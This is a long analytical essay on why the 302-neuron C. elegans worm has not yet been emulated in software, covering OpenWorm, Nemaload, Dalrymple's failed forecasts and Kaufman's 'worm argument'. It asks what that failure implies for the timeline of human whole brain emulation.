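# The failure to emulate the C. elegans worm as evidence about when human brains will be emulated

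## The worm as a test of brain emulation, up to 2011

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan, which would behave as the brain did because the same processes were going on inside it. Nobody has done this for a person. The obvious animal to try first is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986 but still have no working emulation. Some writers infer from this that emulating a human brain must be very far off. Jeff Kaufman presented this "worm argument" on the forum LessWrong in October 2011, and a user called niconiconi renewed it there ten years later.

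### Emulation, simulation and uploading

The usual definitions of simulation and emulation come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causal processes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail.

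They also give a strict version. A system has a state x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory, or report that it was gone.

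People often use "uploading" to mean brain emulation in general. Strictly, an upload is an emulation of one particular person or animal, including what that individual has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom rank this above a "species generic" emulation, which can do everything a typical member of the species can but doesn't reproduce any particular individual.

The central hypothesis of brain emulation is that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, in enough detail that any finer workings don't matter. If that is right, C. elegans, with its 302 neurons, looks like a good animal on which to demonstrate it.

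The date mattered to forecasters because of what emulation might lead to. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that cheaply copied minds would bring a sharp transition in which wages fell while total wealth rose. According to Kaufman, Hanson also thought emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. If so, a forecast for emulation is roughly a forecast for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom saw a practical attraction in emulation too, because it had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was.

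### The worm and its wiring map

*C. elegans* is unusually well suited to this kind of work. The National Human Genome Research Institute notes that the worm is transparent, so biologists can see inside it with a microscope. Most individuals are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so laboratory worms are nearly identical genetically. Their nervous systems also have nearly the same layout, so biologists have been able to name every neuron.

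The map took years to make by hand. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, preserved worms chemically, cut them into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photographed the slices under an electron microscope. They then traced each nerve fibre from picture to picture across some 8,000 prints, mostly with drafting pens. They sorted the neurons into 118 classes and counted about 5,000 chemical synapses (contacts where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next), 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, describes the result as the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. Neuroscientists now call such a map a connectome.

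The map was pieced together from several worms, and one section towards the rear comes from a male because the team had no hermaphrodite slices for it. White and colleagues could join the pieces because the structure varied so little between worms, though later work has found that some chemical synapses differ even between genetically identical animals. An emulation built on the 1986 map could therefore at best represent a generic member of the species, not a particular individual, so Kaufman was using the word loosely when he wrote of "uploading" a nematode.

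A more serious limitation is that a connectome shows which neurons touch but not what the contacts do. One neuron may excite or inhibit another, strongly or weakly. Modellers represent this with a single number, the synaptic weight, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Electron micrographs of dead tissue do not show these weights. The classic way to measure them is to put electrodes on living cells, but White and colleagues considered the worm too small for that. They looked for hints about which motor neurons excite and which inhibit in other researchers' recordings from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm a hundred times longer. Even with later techniques, the practical limit for recording with electrodes is about three neurons at once, according to a worm researcher's 2025 essay in Asterisk.

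White and colleagues, who made the connectome, also warned in print, 25 years before Kaufman's post, that it was an incomplete description of how the worm works. They said the anatomy was unlikely to match the functional connectivity exactly, meaning the measured effect of activating one neuron on the activity of another. Some signalling chemicals travel well beyond the point of release and reach neurons with no synapse joining them to the sender. A wiring map does not show this extrasynaptic signalling.

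### Three early attempts

Kaufman went looking for projects that had tried to assemble a whole worm in software, and found three.

The first project was NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, around 1997. The plan was to model the worm's body, every neuron and synapse, and a full set of senses. According to the history pages of OpenWorm, a later volunteer project with the same ambition, the Oregon group released four papers on pieces of the model but never finished the whole. Kaufman could not tell whether anyone had ever funded the full model. In one of the group's papers, Ferree, Marcotte and Lockery trained artificial neural networks to steer a simulated worm through a chemical environment. The simulated worms used strategies resembling those of real ones, but although biology constrained the networks, their behaviour came from training.

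A group centred on Tokyo announced the second attempt in *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998), by Hiroaki Kitano, Shugo Hamahashi and Sean Luke. They wanted to build a complete synthetic model of the worm's cellular structure and function, including its development. They published an initial report, and Kaufman found nothing after it.

The third, Hiroshima University's Virtual C. elegans, got furthest. In *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans with a Touch-response Circuit* (2005), Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake modelled the neurons that make a worm back away from a touch on the head and move forward from a touch on the tail, and connected them to a jointed body of twelve links. They took the wiring from the 1986 map. They said the weights of the connections were impossible to measure in living worms, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly keeps the better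 candidate solutions and makes new ones from them. It adjusted the weights of 47 chemical synapses and 9 gap junctions until the circuit responded correctly to a touch in front, a touch behind and no touch. In a test, the model then reversed when touched in front for two seconds and moved forward when touched behind for two seconds.

This result is much weaker than it sounds, because three conditions cannot single out one set of 56 weights. Presumably a great many other sets would have turned the model around just as well. The neurons also didn't generate the crawling. Nobody had located the worm's own rhythm generators, so the modellers fed in ready-made sine waves, one for each direction, and the touch circuit only blocked one or the other. A companion paper, *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans with Neural Oscillators* (2005), offers somewhat better evidence. Suzuki, Goto and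 colleagues deleted classes of neurons to imitate known mutants, and the model's movements came to resemble those of the mutants. Still, the weights were chosen to produce the touch response, a step Kaufman called "kind of cheating", so the response was a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

### Kaufman's argument and its arithmetic

Kaufman had expected to find successful projects, and raised his estimate of the difficulty when he found none. The reasoning in Kaufman's LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), comes to this:

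1. The worm is about the easiest case there is: 302 neurons, mapped for 25 years and studied for decades.
2. Computers had been able to run a model of that size for at least as long, so lack of computing power does not explain the failure.
3. Several groups tried and moved on, leaving models that were incomplete or partly filled in by guesswork.
4. A human brain would take far more discovery than a worm's.
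5. Therefore human emulation is a very long way off, "probably hundreds of years".

Pressed in the comments for the source of that figure, Kaufman gave a calculation. The worm had taken 25 years and might take 10 more. A person might need 100 times as much discovery and innovation. Early success would attract more people, which might speed the work up tenfold. In symbols, with R for the ratio of discovery needed and B for the boost in effort:

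years to a human emulation = (R / B) × (25 + 10) = (100 / 10) × 35 = 350

Kaufman attached "very wide error bars" to this estimate, and they are warranted because Kaufman measured neither the ratio nor the boost. The answer would fall to 35 years if the boost were 100 instead of 10, and rise to 3,500 if the ratio were 1,000 and the boost stayed at 10. The worm's record affects the estimate only through the 35-year figure for the worm, and each extra year spent on the worm adds ten years to the human figure.

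Commenters criticized the ratio. One cited the Human Genome Project, where most of the work seemed to lie in developing the methods, after which the sequencing went quickly. Another thought the main obstacle was the complexity of single cells, which is much the same problem in worms and people, so the first worm emulation would arrive when human ones were already close. A third said it would be more worrying to have had a working worm emulation for a decade with no progress on a snail. That is a good point, since a single unfinished emulation gives no information about how the difficulty grows from one nervous system to the next.

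Kaufman replied that a finished worm would represent perhaps 1% of the work on methods, and listed reasons to think worm methods would not carry over to people. Worms are transparent, and thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell at once. They have few enough inputs and outputs to characterise fully, their neural structure does not change while it is running, and they learn little. Kaufman conceded that this was not strong evidence. The list makes it plausible that much work would remain after the worm, but it gives no reason to choose a factor of 100 over 5 or 5,000. The difference in learning is also a matter of degree, because worms do learn to associate smells with food or harm, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

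On 2 November Kaufman reworked the post for a personal blog, as *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). By then commenters had mentioned two active projects, OpenWorm and David Dalrymple's project at MIT, later called Nemaload. Dalrymple's project relied on optogenetics, in which chosen neurons are genetically altered so that light can switch them on or off. With these projects under way, Kaufman expected a worm simulation in about ten years, around 2021.

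The calculation also changed, to (100/10) × (15 + 10) = 250 years. The estimate fell because Kaufman now counted from the first simulation projects in the 1990s instead of from the wiring map, not because of new evidence about difficulty. A footnote allowed that 25 years might still be the right number. The ratio left out progress in computing and scanning, which Kaufman thought was moving quickly on its own. This omission fits poorly with the earlier list, because the worm's transparency and thinness are largely advantages for getting data out of the animal.

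The blog post's conclusion was more modest than the forum post's "hundreds of years". Kaufman doubted that anyone would be uploaded "in this century", but he acknowledged huge uncertainties. Boosts to human intelligence might speed things up, he wrote, and a shortage of cheap fossil fuels might stop them. His conclusion could still be right even if the arithmetic were off by a good deal. With a ratio of 100 and 25 years for the worm, it holds as long as the boost stays below a factor of roughly thirty.

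### Hayworth and Larson on where to start

Kaufman wrote to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist working on brain scanning, who doubted the assumption behind all of this, that the worm is the easy case. Hayworth had talked several times with David Hall, who ran the anatomical archive WormAtlas and had helped collect the original connectome data. According to Hayworth, Hall advised against spending time simulating the worm from the existing datasets, because so little was known about how its neurons and synapses function. "We don't know even the sign of many synapses," Hayworth wrote in the exchange, which Kaufman's blog post reproduces.

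Hayworth preferred the retina, for which good working models already existed. He thought it might be "far easier" to emulate a well-mapped piece of mammalian brain than the worm, despite the worm's small size. Kaufman asked whether this meant that even a nanometre-scale scan of a whole brain would not be enough unless the image showed whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth agreed, and added that the visible clues to this were already well known in systems like the retina. He said they would become clearer elsewhere once researchers routinely combined large-scale electron microscopy with recordings of activity in the same tissue.

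Stephen Larson, a co-founder of OpenWorm, disagreed on almost every point of comparison. No retina connectome existed in 2011, and specialists still argued about the retina's cell types, while every cell in the worm had been named. Altering genes was orders of magnitude easier in worms, and so was calcium imaging, which films neural activity using proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell. A simulation also needs known inputs and outputs, which Larson thought were far harder to determine for a piece of mammalian brain than for a whole worm.

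The two were partly answering different questions. Hayworth asked where function could already be inferred from structure, and Larson asked where the missing measurements would be easiest to make. If Hayworth was right that a small nervous system can be harder to emulate than a well-studied piece of a large one, neuron count is a poor guide to difficulty, and 25 years without a worm emulation are weak evidence about human brains. If Larson was right, the failure is stronger evidence, because it happened where the conditions were best.

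Larson accepted that the signs were missing. He called them "known unknowns" and said a simulation could use provisional values until someone measured the real ones. He argued that building the framework first would show experimenters which gaps to fill. Methods for reading the signs with fluorescent proteins already existed, he said, but government agencies had shown very little interest in paying for anyone to apply them to the worm.

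## What OpenWorm and Nemaload attempted, and how far they got

The worm's wiring map leaves out most of the numbers a working model needs. OpenWorm planned to build the whole worm in software with provisional values and correct them as measurements came in, whereas Nemaload planned to make the measurements itself.

An equation for a single neuron shows what was missing. A simple version is:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − Eᵢ) + Σⱼ nᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ s(Vⱼ)

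Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards a resting value Eᵢ at a speed set by the time constant τᵢ. The sum adds the input from each neighbour j, which is the number of synapses from j to i, nᵢⱼ, times the effect of each synapse, wᵢⱼ, times the amount of transmitter j releases at its present voltage, s(Vⱼ). Gap junctions would add a similar term.

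The connectome supplies nᵢⱼ, the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the synaptic weight wᵢⱼ, τᵢ, Eᵢ, the shape of s, or the rule by which any of these change when the worm learns. According to the essay in Asterisk, learning alters neurons' firing thresholds as well as synaptic weights, so a model built only on a static map cannot learn.

Dalrymple made the same point in the comments on Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation*. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the component symbols. One reader took this to mean that even a complete 5-nanometre scan of a brain would not be enough to emulate the person. Dalrymple replied that such a scan contains far more than a connectome, especially if the tissue has been stained, and that some visible features might predict the missing values. He couldn't promise this, because nobody yet knew which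 values mattered, even in the worm.

### OpenWorm up to 2015

OpenWorm grew out of a tweet. On 1 January 2010 Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, told the Whole Brain Catalog, a project for collecting data on mouse brains, that his new year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, pitched the idea in a five-minute talk that August. By OpenWorm's account, the two of them and another engineer, Matteo Cantarelli, decided during a call in January 2011 to start the project. Within weeks they had teamed up with Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, who were already building a simulated worm, CyberElegans, in Russia.

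Larson explained the plan in a comment on Kaufman's post. The volunteers had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard language for describing neurons to a computer. They would add the connections, then whatever they could find about the neurons' electrical properties, and attach the result to a soft simulated body. If the virtual worm moved wrongly, they would know something was wrong with the simulated neurons.

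The volunteers built a good deal of this. OpenWorm lists a NeuroML model of the connectome, an anatomical browser, and Sibernetic, a program that simulates muscle, membranes and the surrounding fluid as particles. Another program, Geppetto, lets different kinds of simulators run together. In May 2014 the project raised $121,000 on Kickstarter. But OpenWorm acknowledges in the same list that the neuron model lacks the "biophysical properties of the neurons". These properties are most of the unknowns in the equation above, and better software for the body could not supply them.

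OpenWorm became famous for a Lego robot. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, another co-founder, ran a simulation of the connectome in the small wheeled robot, which behaved somewhat like a worm. The website Science Alert reported that scientists had uploaded an animal. *Simulating C. elegans*, a LessWrong post about the robot, more accurately described the method as "just fudging it".

Kaufman answered the press reports in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). As far as he could tell, Busbice had set every connection's weight to +1 or −1, and Kaufman could only guess how he had chosen between them. Each simulated neuron fired when its summed input passed a threshold. A commenter pointed out that the worm's neurons don't seem to produce such spikes at all, and thought Busbice lucky to get even simple "Braitenberg-like" behaviour. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had shown that a vehicle with a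 couple of wires from its sensors to its motors can look purposeful. The robot is weak evidence mainly because very simple wiring can make a machine turn away from things, so its success doesn't show that the worm's particular wiring produced the behaviour. It would have been more informative to scramble the connections and see whether the robot did any worse.

Larson's estimate was more restrained than the headlines. In a 2015 interview with CNN, which niconiconi's 2021 post quotes, he said the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. The figure is hard to interpret because nobody had a list of the remaining work to measure it against.

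### OpenWorm in 2026

The project is still running, and its neural model, c302, resembles the equation above but is more detailed. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document, describes 302 neurons with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, which suits the worm. It also lists three known approximations. All the neurons share one set of ion channels (the pores that carry current through a cell's membrane), borrowed from a model of worm muscle because recordings from neurons were scarce. Every chemical synapse has the same strength, 0.09 nanosiemens. Each neuron is a plain sphere, with no branches. After fifteen years, the default model took nᵢⱼ from the connectome, but most of its other values were guesses applied uniformly across neurons or synapses.

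In 2018 the group got a circuit of 37 motor neurons and two command neurons to send alternating waves of muscle activity from head to tail, the pattern a worm uses to crawl forward. But the modellers supplied the rhythm themselves, by injecting regular pulses of current into two of the motor neurons to stand in for a rhythm generator they supposed the worm has. They also drove the head muscles directly. The circuit itself passed the wave down the body, with the two sides alternating. It did more than the Hiroshima group's touch circuit, but its weights were still assumed.

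OpenWorm judges its success mainly by movement. The virtual worm's forward speed and the wavelength, frequency and amplitude of its bending should fall within 15% of measurements from William Schafer's laboratory, and its movement should be correctly classed as crawling or swimming. In its roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) reports that the present model already meets the 15% standard. This is hard to believe as it stands, because the roadmap also describes the comparison software as broken, and the design document marks several of the necessary scripts "to be created". The standard run also lasts only 15 milliseconds, whereas a real worm takes about a second or two to complete one crawling wave. Longer runs are possible, but the program that makes the videos runs out of memory after two seconds.

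Even if the model passed cleanly, that would show only that its outward behaviour matched the worm's, which is simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. As with the Hiroshima model, many sets of weights could presumably pass. OpenWorm plans a stricter test, which would compare the pattern of correlations among the model's neurons with the pattern in recordings from living worms and require a correlation above 0.5 between the two.

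The roadmap's next scientific step is to divide the model's 302 identical neurons into 128 distinct classes by September 2026. Almost none of these classes has been recorded electrically, so the plan is to infer each one's ion channels from the genes it expresses, after calibrating the method on about 20 neurons that have been measured. The roadmap rates this as the riskiest step, since gene expression may not predict the currents well enough. The target for fitting the strengths of individual synapses is June 2027, and a complete worm of 959 cells has no target date.

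Somebody has to repair the tools before any of that can happen. The roadmap divides the repairs into five parts, none of which had a named owner, and estimates that they would take 133 hours in total, or three to four weeks for one person. Some of OpenWorm's slowness therefore reflects how few people work on it, and is poor evidence about how hard worms are to emulate. But repaired tools would not supply the missing weights, and the Asterisk essay attributes the project's small progress over the past decade to the lack of data.

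### Nemaload's planned loop

Dalrymple wanted to get the data from living worms, by stimulating individual neurons thousands of times and recording what the rest of the network did. Baudiš, in *Mind Uploading in C. Elegans*, a set of slides by one of his collaborators, divides the work into genetics, imaging, perturbation and modelling, with feedback between the stages. One turn of the loop would go like this:

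1. Alter the worm's genes so that its neurons glow when active and respond to light.
2. Aim a laser at one neuron and switch it on. The planned technique, two-photon holography, shapes the light so that it reaches a chosen spot in three dimensions.
3. Film all the other neurons at the same time, with a microscope that follows the moving worm.
4. Fit a statistical model to everything recorded so far.
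5. Let the model choose the stimulus that would teach it most, and go back to step 2.

The purpose of the stimulation is to separate cause from correlation. If two neurons always light up together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Switching one on and watching the other shows whether the first affects the second, though the effect may pass through neurons in between. The model is then used to infer the individual wᵢⱼ from these measured effects.

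Recording every neuron at once makes the plan less laborious. The worm has 302 × 301 = 90,902 ordered pairs of neurons, but stimulating one neuron while recording the others tests 301 pairs, so 302 stimuli would cover every pair once. Testing combinations would take far more experiments, because there are 45,451 ways to stimulate two neurons at a time, and a neuron's effect may also depend on what the worm is doing. No laboratory could test every combination of neurons and behavior, so Dalrymple wanted software to choose the experiments.

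The worm's transparency and genetic uniformity suit this plan. But its body acts as a cylindrical lens and distorts the image, and its nervous system has little symmetry to exploit. Dalrymple expected "suitably clever optical and computational tricks" to overcome both problems.

### How far Nemaload got

In April 2012 the project had barely started. In *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012), posted under the name davidad, Dalrymple wrote that he was still doing coursework and laboratory training for a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard, and that he still planned to upload a worm for his thesis. He expected the finished simulation to run in real time on a laptop, and the graphics and body physics to need at least five times as much computing as the nervous system.

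He did not expect success to persuade everyone, since sceptics could say that he hadn't modelled learning or that worm neurons don't spike. But he thought a working worm emulation would give an upper bound on the computing power a human upload needs, accurate to within "an order of magnitude or two".

Project Nemaload produced mostly software. Its public code includes a control display for a light-field microscope (which captures depth in a single exposure), a program for working out a worm's posture from a stack of images, tools for extracting neural signals, and an image viewer called Nemashow. For the modelling stage, there is a small network of artificial neurons on which to practise fitting. Baudiš's summary of the state of the work lists theory, the viewer, corrected neuron positions and basic image processing, but no results from the genetics or perturbation stages. The challenges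 it lists include a "very small team" and no idea how to account for hormones. One commenter on Kaufman's 2014 post believed that the optogenetic work never got done, which would mean that the project never completed the loop even once.

Dalrymple appears to have left Nemaload in 2013, about a year later than both niconiconi and the Asterisk essay state. 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple Update On Project NEMALOAD* (July 2013) showed him demonstrating Nemashow as an independent scientist with money from the Thiel Foundation. Much of the code dates from that autumn, and OpenWorm's history gives October 2013 as the end of the project. Dalrymple later attributed the cancellation partly to lack of funds.

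### Dalrymple's forecasts

In the 2011 thread, Dalrymple said he expected to finish his work on the worm in two or three years. The pseudonymous writer gwern asked for a prediction precise enough to register on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that it would exist on 1 January 2020.

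Other commenters objected at once. One thought that a disaster on the scale of a collapse of civilisation might alone account for the remaining 0.2%, before counting ordinary delays. Dalrymple then divided the 0.2%, giving 0.04% to an event that disrupted neuroscience, including the collapse of science or civilisation, and 0.16% to the worm being so hard to emulate that it took eight years. He accepted that this was probably the planning fallacy, underestimating how long one's own projects will take, but said that knowing about the fallacy didn't make it go away. Someone suggested taking 10 to 15 percentage points off any technological forecast. Another asked to bet at his odds, which at 99.8% would be 499 to 1. A third, reasoning only from how optimistic doctoral students tend to be in their first years, put 90% on there being no worm emulation by 2015.

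Taken together, Dalrymple's two forecasts imply that if the project had not succeeded by 2014, he would still have been about 99% sure that it would by 2020. He allowed a 24% chance of missing the 2014 date, and 23.8 of those 24 percentage points went to success by 2020. That left almost no room for the possibility that a failure in 2014 would reveal a deeper problem.

gwern also complained that nobody had defined "complete" or "functional". Dalrymple declined to, since his own test was whether the result felt satisfying to him. In the end the vagueness made no difference. gwern entered the forecasts on PredictionBook as numbers 4123 and 4124, and a later reply in the thread reports that both were judged wrong. niconiconi's post says they were never recorded, which is a mistake.

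### The trained-worm test

By late 2014, Nemaload had stalled and the Lego robot was in the news. In a post that year, Kaufman tried to define what would count as uploading a worm. He noted that a worm can learn to seek out a temperature it associates with food. It grows no new neurons or connections when it learns this, so Kaufman concluded that it must be changing the weights of its existing connections. The existing simulations all used fixed weights, and none of those weights came from an actual worm.

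He proposed that researchers train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in another, then scan both groups and build a simulation of each worm. They would present the simulated stimulus to the simulated worms and see whether each responded as its original did. Kaufman called this "good progress" but also wanted a demonstration that the simulated worms could learn in the same way.

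The test is good because the two groups of worms start with nearly the same wiring. A model of the generic worm would predict the same response for both groups, so it would do no better than chance, however well it simulated crawling. With two possible responses, five worms in each group, and blind scoring, guessing would get all ten right less than 1% of the time. By contrast, a model that captured none of a worm's memories could still meet OpenWorm's 15% standard.

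A commenter objected that one number per synapse would probably not be enough, and that neuropeptides, which carry signals outside synapses, likely mattered too. Kaufman agreed, but thought the synaptic weights were almost certainly necessary. To pass his test, the scan has to capture enough of a worm's memory, whatever that consists of, for the copy to behave as that worm was trained to.

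## The 2021 post "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years" and the replies

By the autumn of 2021, both of Dalrymple's target dates had passed without a worm emulation. The LessWrong user niconiconi had read about the idea on Wikipedia a decade earlier and wanted to know why it had stalled. LessWrong seemed to have nothing newer than Kaufman's 2011 post, so on 1 October niconiconi published a sequel, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. In it, niconiconi claimed that neither OpenWorm nor Nemaload had made significant progress or produced a simulation that behaved like a worm. The post ended by quoting Kaufman's conclusion, "probably hundreds of years", and asking what the "unsolvable difficulties" were.

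The 2021 post provided less new evidence than its title suggests. Kaufman's 350-year calculation had already allowed ten more years for finishing the worm emulation, so readers learned only that the emulation was behind that schedule.

niconiconi then added three updates. One brought in Kaufman's 2014 post about the missing synaptic weights, along with a remark by Dalrymple that $1 million in seed money would have saved his project. Another quoted someone who had attended a 2020 workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where a speaker, whom niconiconi identified as Dalrymple, described the failed attempt. As the attendee understood it, the technology to solve the problem could now be built, but nobody was interested in building it. The third update directed readers to comments from people in the field, Dalrymple among them, and to a list of recent work. So within about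 a week the explanation had moved from unsolvable difficulties towards missing instruments and missing money, though the title stayed the same.

In a later statement, niconiconi described the post as a review of progress and a request for information, and denied that it was ever "an exercise of forecasting or world modeling". It was niconiconi's first post on the site, and niconiconi had missed both Kaufman's 2014 post and the account of the workshop while researching it. But LessWrong's editors had featured the post on the front page, and local groups had discussed it at meetups. Many readers took it as a lesson about how far off human emulation is.

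### How much anyone had tried

Dalrymple mainly answered that hardly anyone had worked on the problem. He said that almost no one worked in this direction from 2014 to 2017, after his project ended. Nemaload had needed about $1 million and had received about $10,000 from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and about $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Dalrymple also admitted that he had been overconfident.

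He gave three reasons why an academic would avoid such a project. First, scientists usually build a career by advancing their own specialty, but Nemaload needed simultaneous advances in genetics, optics, computer vision and statistical modelling. Second, the result would have been hard to publish well. A finished upload would mainly confirm what most neuroscientists already believe, that learned behaviour is stored in the nervous system, and a partial upload would show even less. Third, most life-science funding is meant to lead to medical treatments, and it is hard to persuade a funder that an uploaded worm will help with Alzheimer's disease.

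How far a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was anyway. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that emulating a worm is very hard. So little was tried that failure was 95% likely even if the task was easy, and 99% likely if it was hard. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the task is very hard, given that the attempt failed:

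(0.50 × 0.99) / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.51

The failure has taught this person almost nothing. Now suppose there had been a full effort, which would have failed 20% of the time on an easy task and 98% of the time on a hard one:

(0.50 × 0.98) / (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.83

Nemaload was much nearer to the first case. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that a project to record the brain activity of larval zebrafish and map the same animals' wiring has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Nemaload had about 1% of that budget, though the comparison is loose because a larval zebrafish has far more neurons than a worm. The $1 million estimate from Dalrymple, who had been 99.8% sure of success by 2020, also looks low by this comparison. OpenWorm did keep going for the whole decade, but its volunteers were writing software, not collecting the missing data.

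But neglect still causes delay. Predicting when human brains will be emulated requires forecasting the effort as well as the difficulty, and the effort remains small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation in 2025. If that continues, Kaufman could be right about the date, though for the wrong reason.

Some of the neglect is specific to worms, though. There was money for studying brains on computers, but very little of it went to the worm. Funders can see a medical use for mapping a mammal's brain, and in 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The European Union had already put about a billion euros into its Human Brain Project, and one commenter on niconiconi's post wondered what OpenWorm could have done with $50 million of it.

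### Rockets and Mars colonies

Another commenter doubted that one missed deadline is strong evidence about the next. Airliners were landing automatically by 1964, and similar guidance could presumably have landed a rocket on its tail around then. SpaceX did this in 2015 with a rocket that had just launched a payload. The commenter asked whether anyone would have concluded that such a landing was centuries away if a poorly funded laboratory had promised one by 1980 and failed. Someone else pointed out that the experimental DC-X rocket had landed on its tail in 1993, on a budget of about $60 million. This supports the original point, because the landing came soon after someone funded a serious attempt.

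Kaufman answered that a colony on Mars was the closer parallel. The rocket comparison assumes that the main ingredients already exist and only need putting together. A colony needs many things that nobody has built, and some obstacles will probably appear only once people live there. Another commenter similarly compared technological forecasting to seeing your destination in the distance, setting off, and finding a maze in between. The rocket example was also chosen with hindsight, from among projects that eventually worked.

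Still, the comparison shows that progress can come in steps. A problem may go untouched for decades and then be solved quickly when a new instrument or a large budget arrives, so multiplying the years already spent to get an estimate, as Kaufman did, is risky. He challenged his critics to name a better method.

A better method is to estimate each part of the work separately, as Schons does for the wiring map. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For a map of a human brain to cost roughly a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. That is a further 10,000-fold drop, and it can be checked against the price of the next few maps. Schons adds similar guesses for the other parts and estimates a first human emulation by the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, with an error of a further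 20 to 50 years. Much of this is guesswork too, but readers can dispute each estimate, which is hard to do with a single ratio of 100.

### Cells or wiring

Both Kaufman and his critics assumed that the worm is a reasonable stand-in for larger animals. Whether that is true depends on what makes emulation difficult.

One commenter on Kaufman's 2011 post thought the difficulty lies mostly inside single cells. If so, solving the worm would solve a large part of the human problem, and human emulation might follow fairly soon. The commenter expected a long gap between worm and human only if complicated wiring were the bigger hurdle.

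But even if wiring and scale are the bigger hurdle for human brains, the failure to emulate the worm isn't evidence of that, because something else has held up the worm emulation. Biologists already had the worm's wiring map, and Schons estimates that a computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The human brain's 86 billion neurons are a good reason to expect a long wait, but that reason doesn't depend on the worm.

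The worm argument therefore works only if worm emulation is held up by problems that researchers would have to solve again in humans. Measurement might be such a problem. Schons, like Kaufman, thinks that methods don't carry over easily between species, and that each species often needs its own breakthroughs in recording.

Schons instead concludes that a fish or a fly could be emulated before the worm, because a larger animal can be easier to record if it tolerates being held still under a microscope. As a worm crawls, its head moves nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that current tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings have captured about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one moving freely. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, likewise names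 scarce experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Commenters suggested other ways the worm might be unrepresentative. In the 2011 replies to Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation*, one argued that such a small nervous system makes little sense without a model of the whole body, whereas researchers could roughly check a simulated mouse brain from its large-scale activity alone. Another answered that the worm has only about 100 muscle cells, which didn't sound unreasonably hard to model. In 2021 someone suggested that evolution may have packed more computation into each of the worm's few neurons than into a typical mammalian neuron. Nobody had the measurements to settle this, but if it is true, the worm is a harder test per neuron than a mouse.

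### A generic worm and a particular one

J Thomas Moros, another commenter, objected that niconiconi had confused simulating a generic worm with uploading a particular one. Modellers can simulate a generic worm using measurements from many animals, but an upload needs measurements from one individual. Kaufman's trained-worm test applies only to uploading.

The distinction is right, but it doesn't explain the lack of progress, because OpenWorm was trying to build the generic worm and hadn't managed that either. The generic version also isn't simply the easier task. A commenter cited work on models of single neurons which found that averaging measurements from several cells can produce a model that behaves like none of them. If several different combinations of values produce the same behaviour in a cell, the average of those combinations may not produce it. A generic worm built from averages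 could fail for the same reason, even if every measurement were correct.

Another reply mentioned an experiment, associated with the cryonics organisation Alcor, that was modestly encouraging for uploading an individual. Worms trained to respond to a smell still remembered it after being frozen and revived. This suggests that at least some of a worm's memory survives in its physical structure when activity stops. A scan of dead tissue could capture only memories that survive this way, but the experiment doesn't show what to look for in the scan.

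delton137 thought "no progress" was too strong, and described a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that went further than the Lego robot. Its simulated worm backed up when it bumped into a wall. The modellers set the strength of each connection in proportion to the number of synapses and, like the robot's maker, used neurons that fire in spikes. Interns seem to have done much of the work over a summer. The model is open to the same doubt as the robot.

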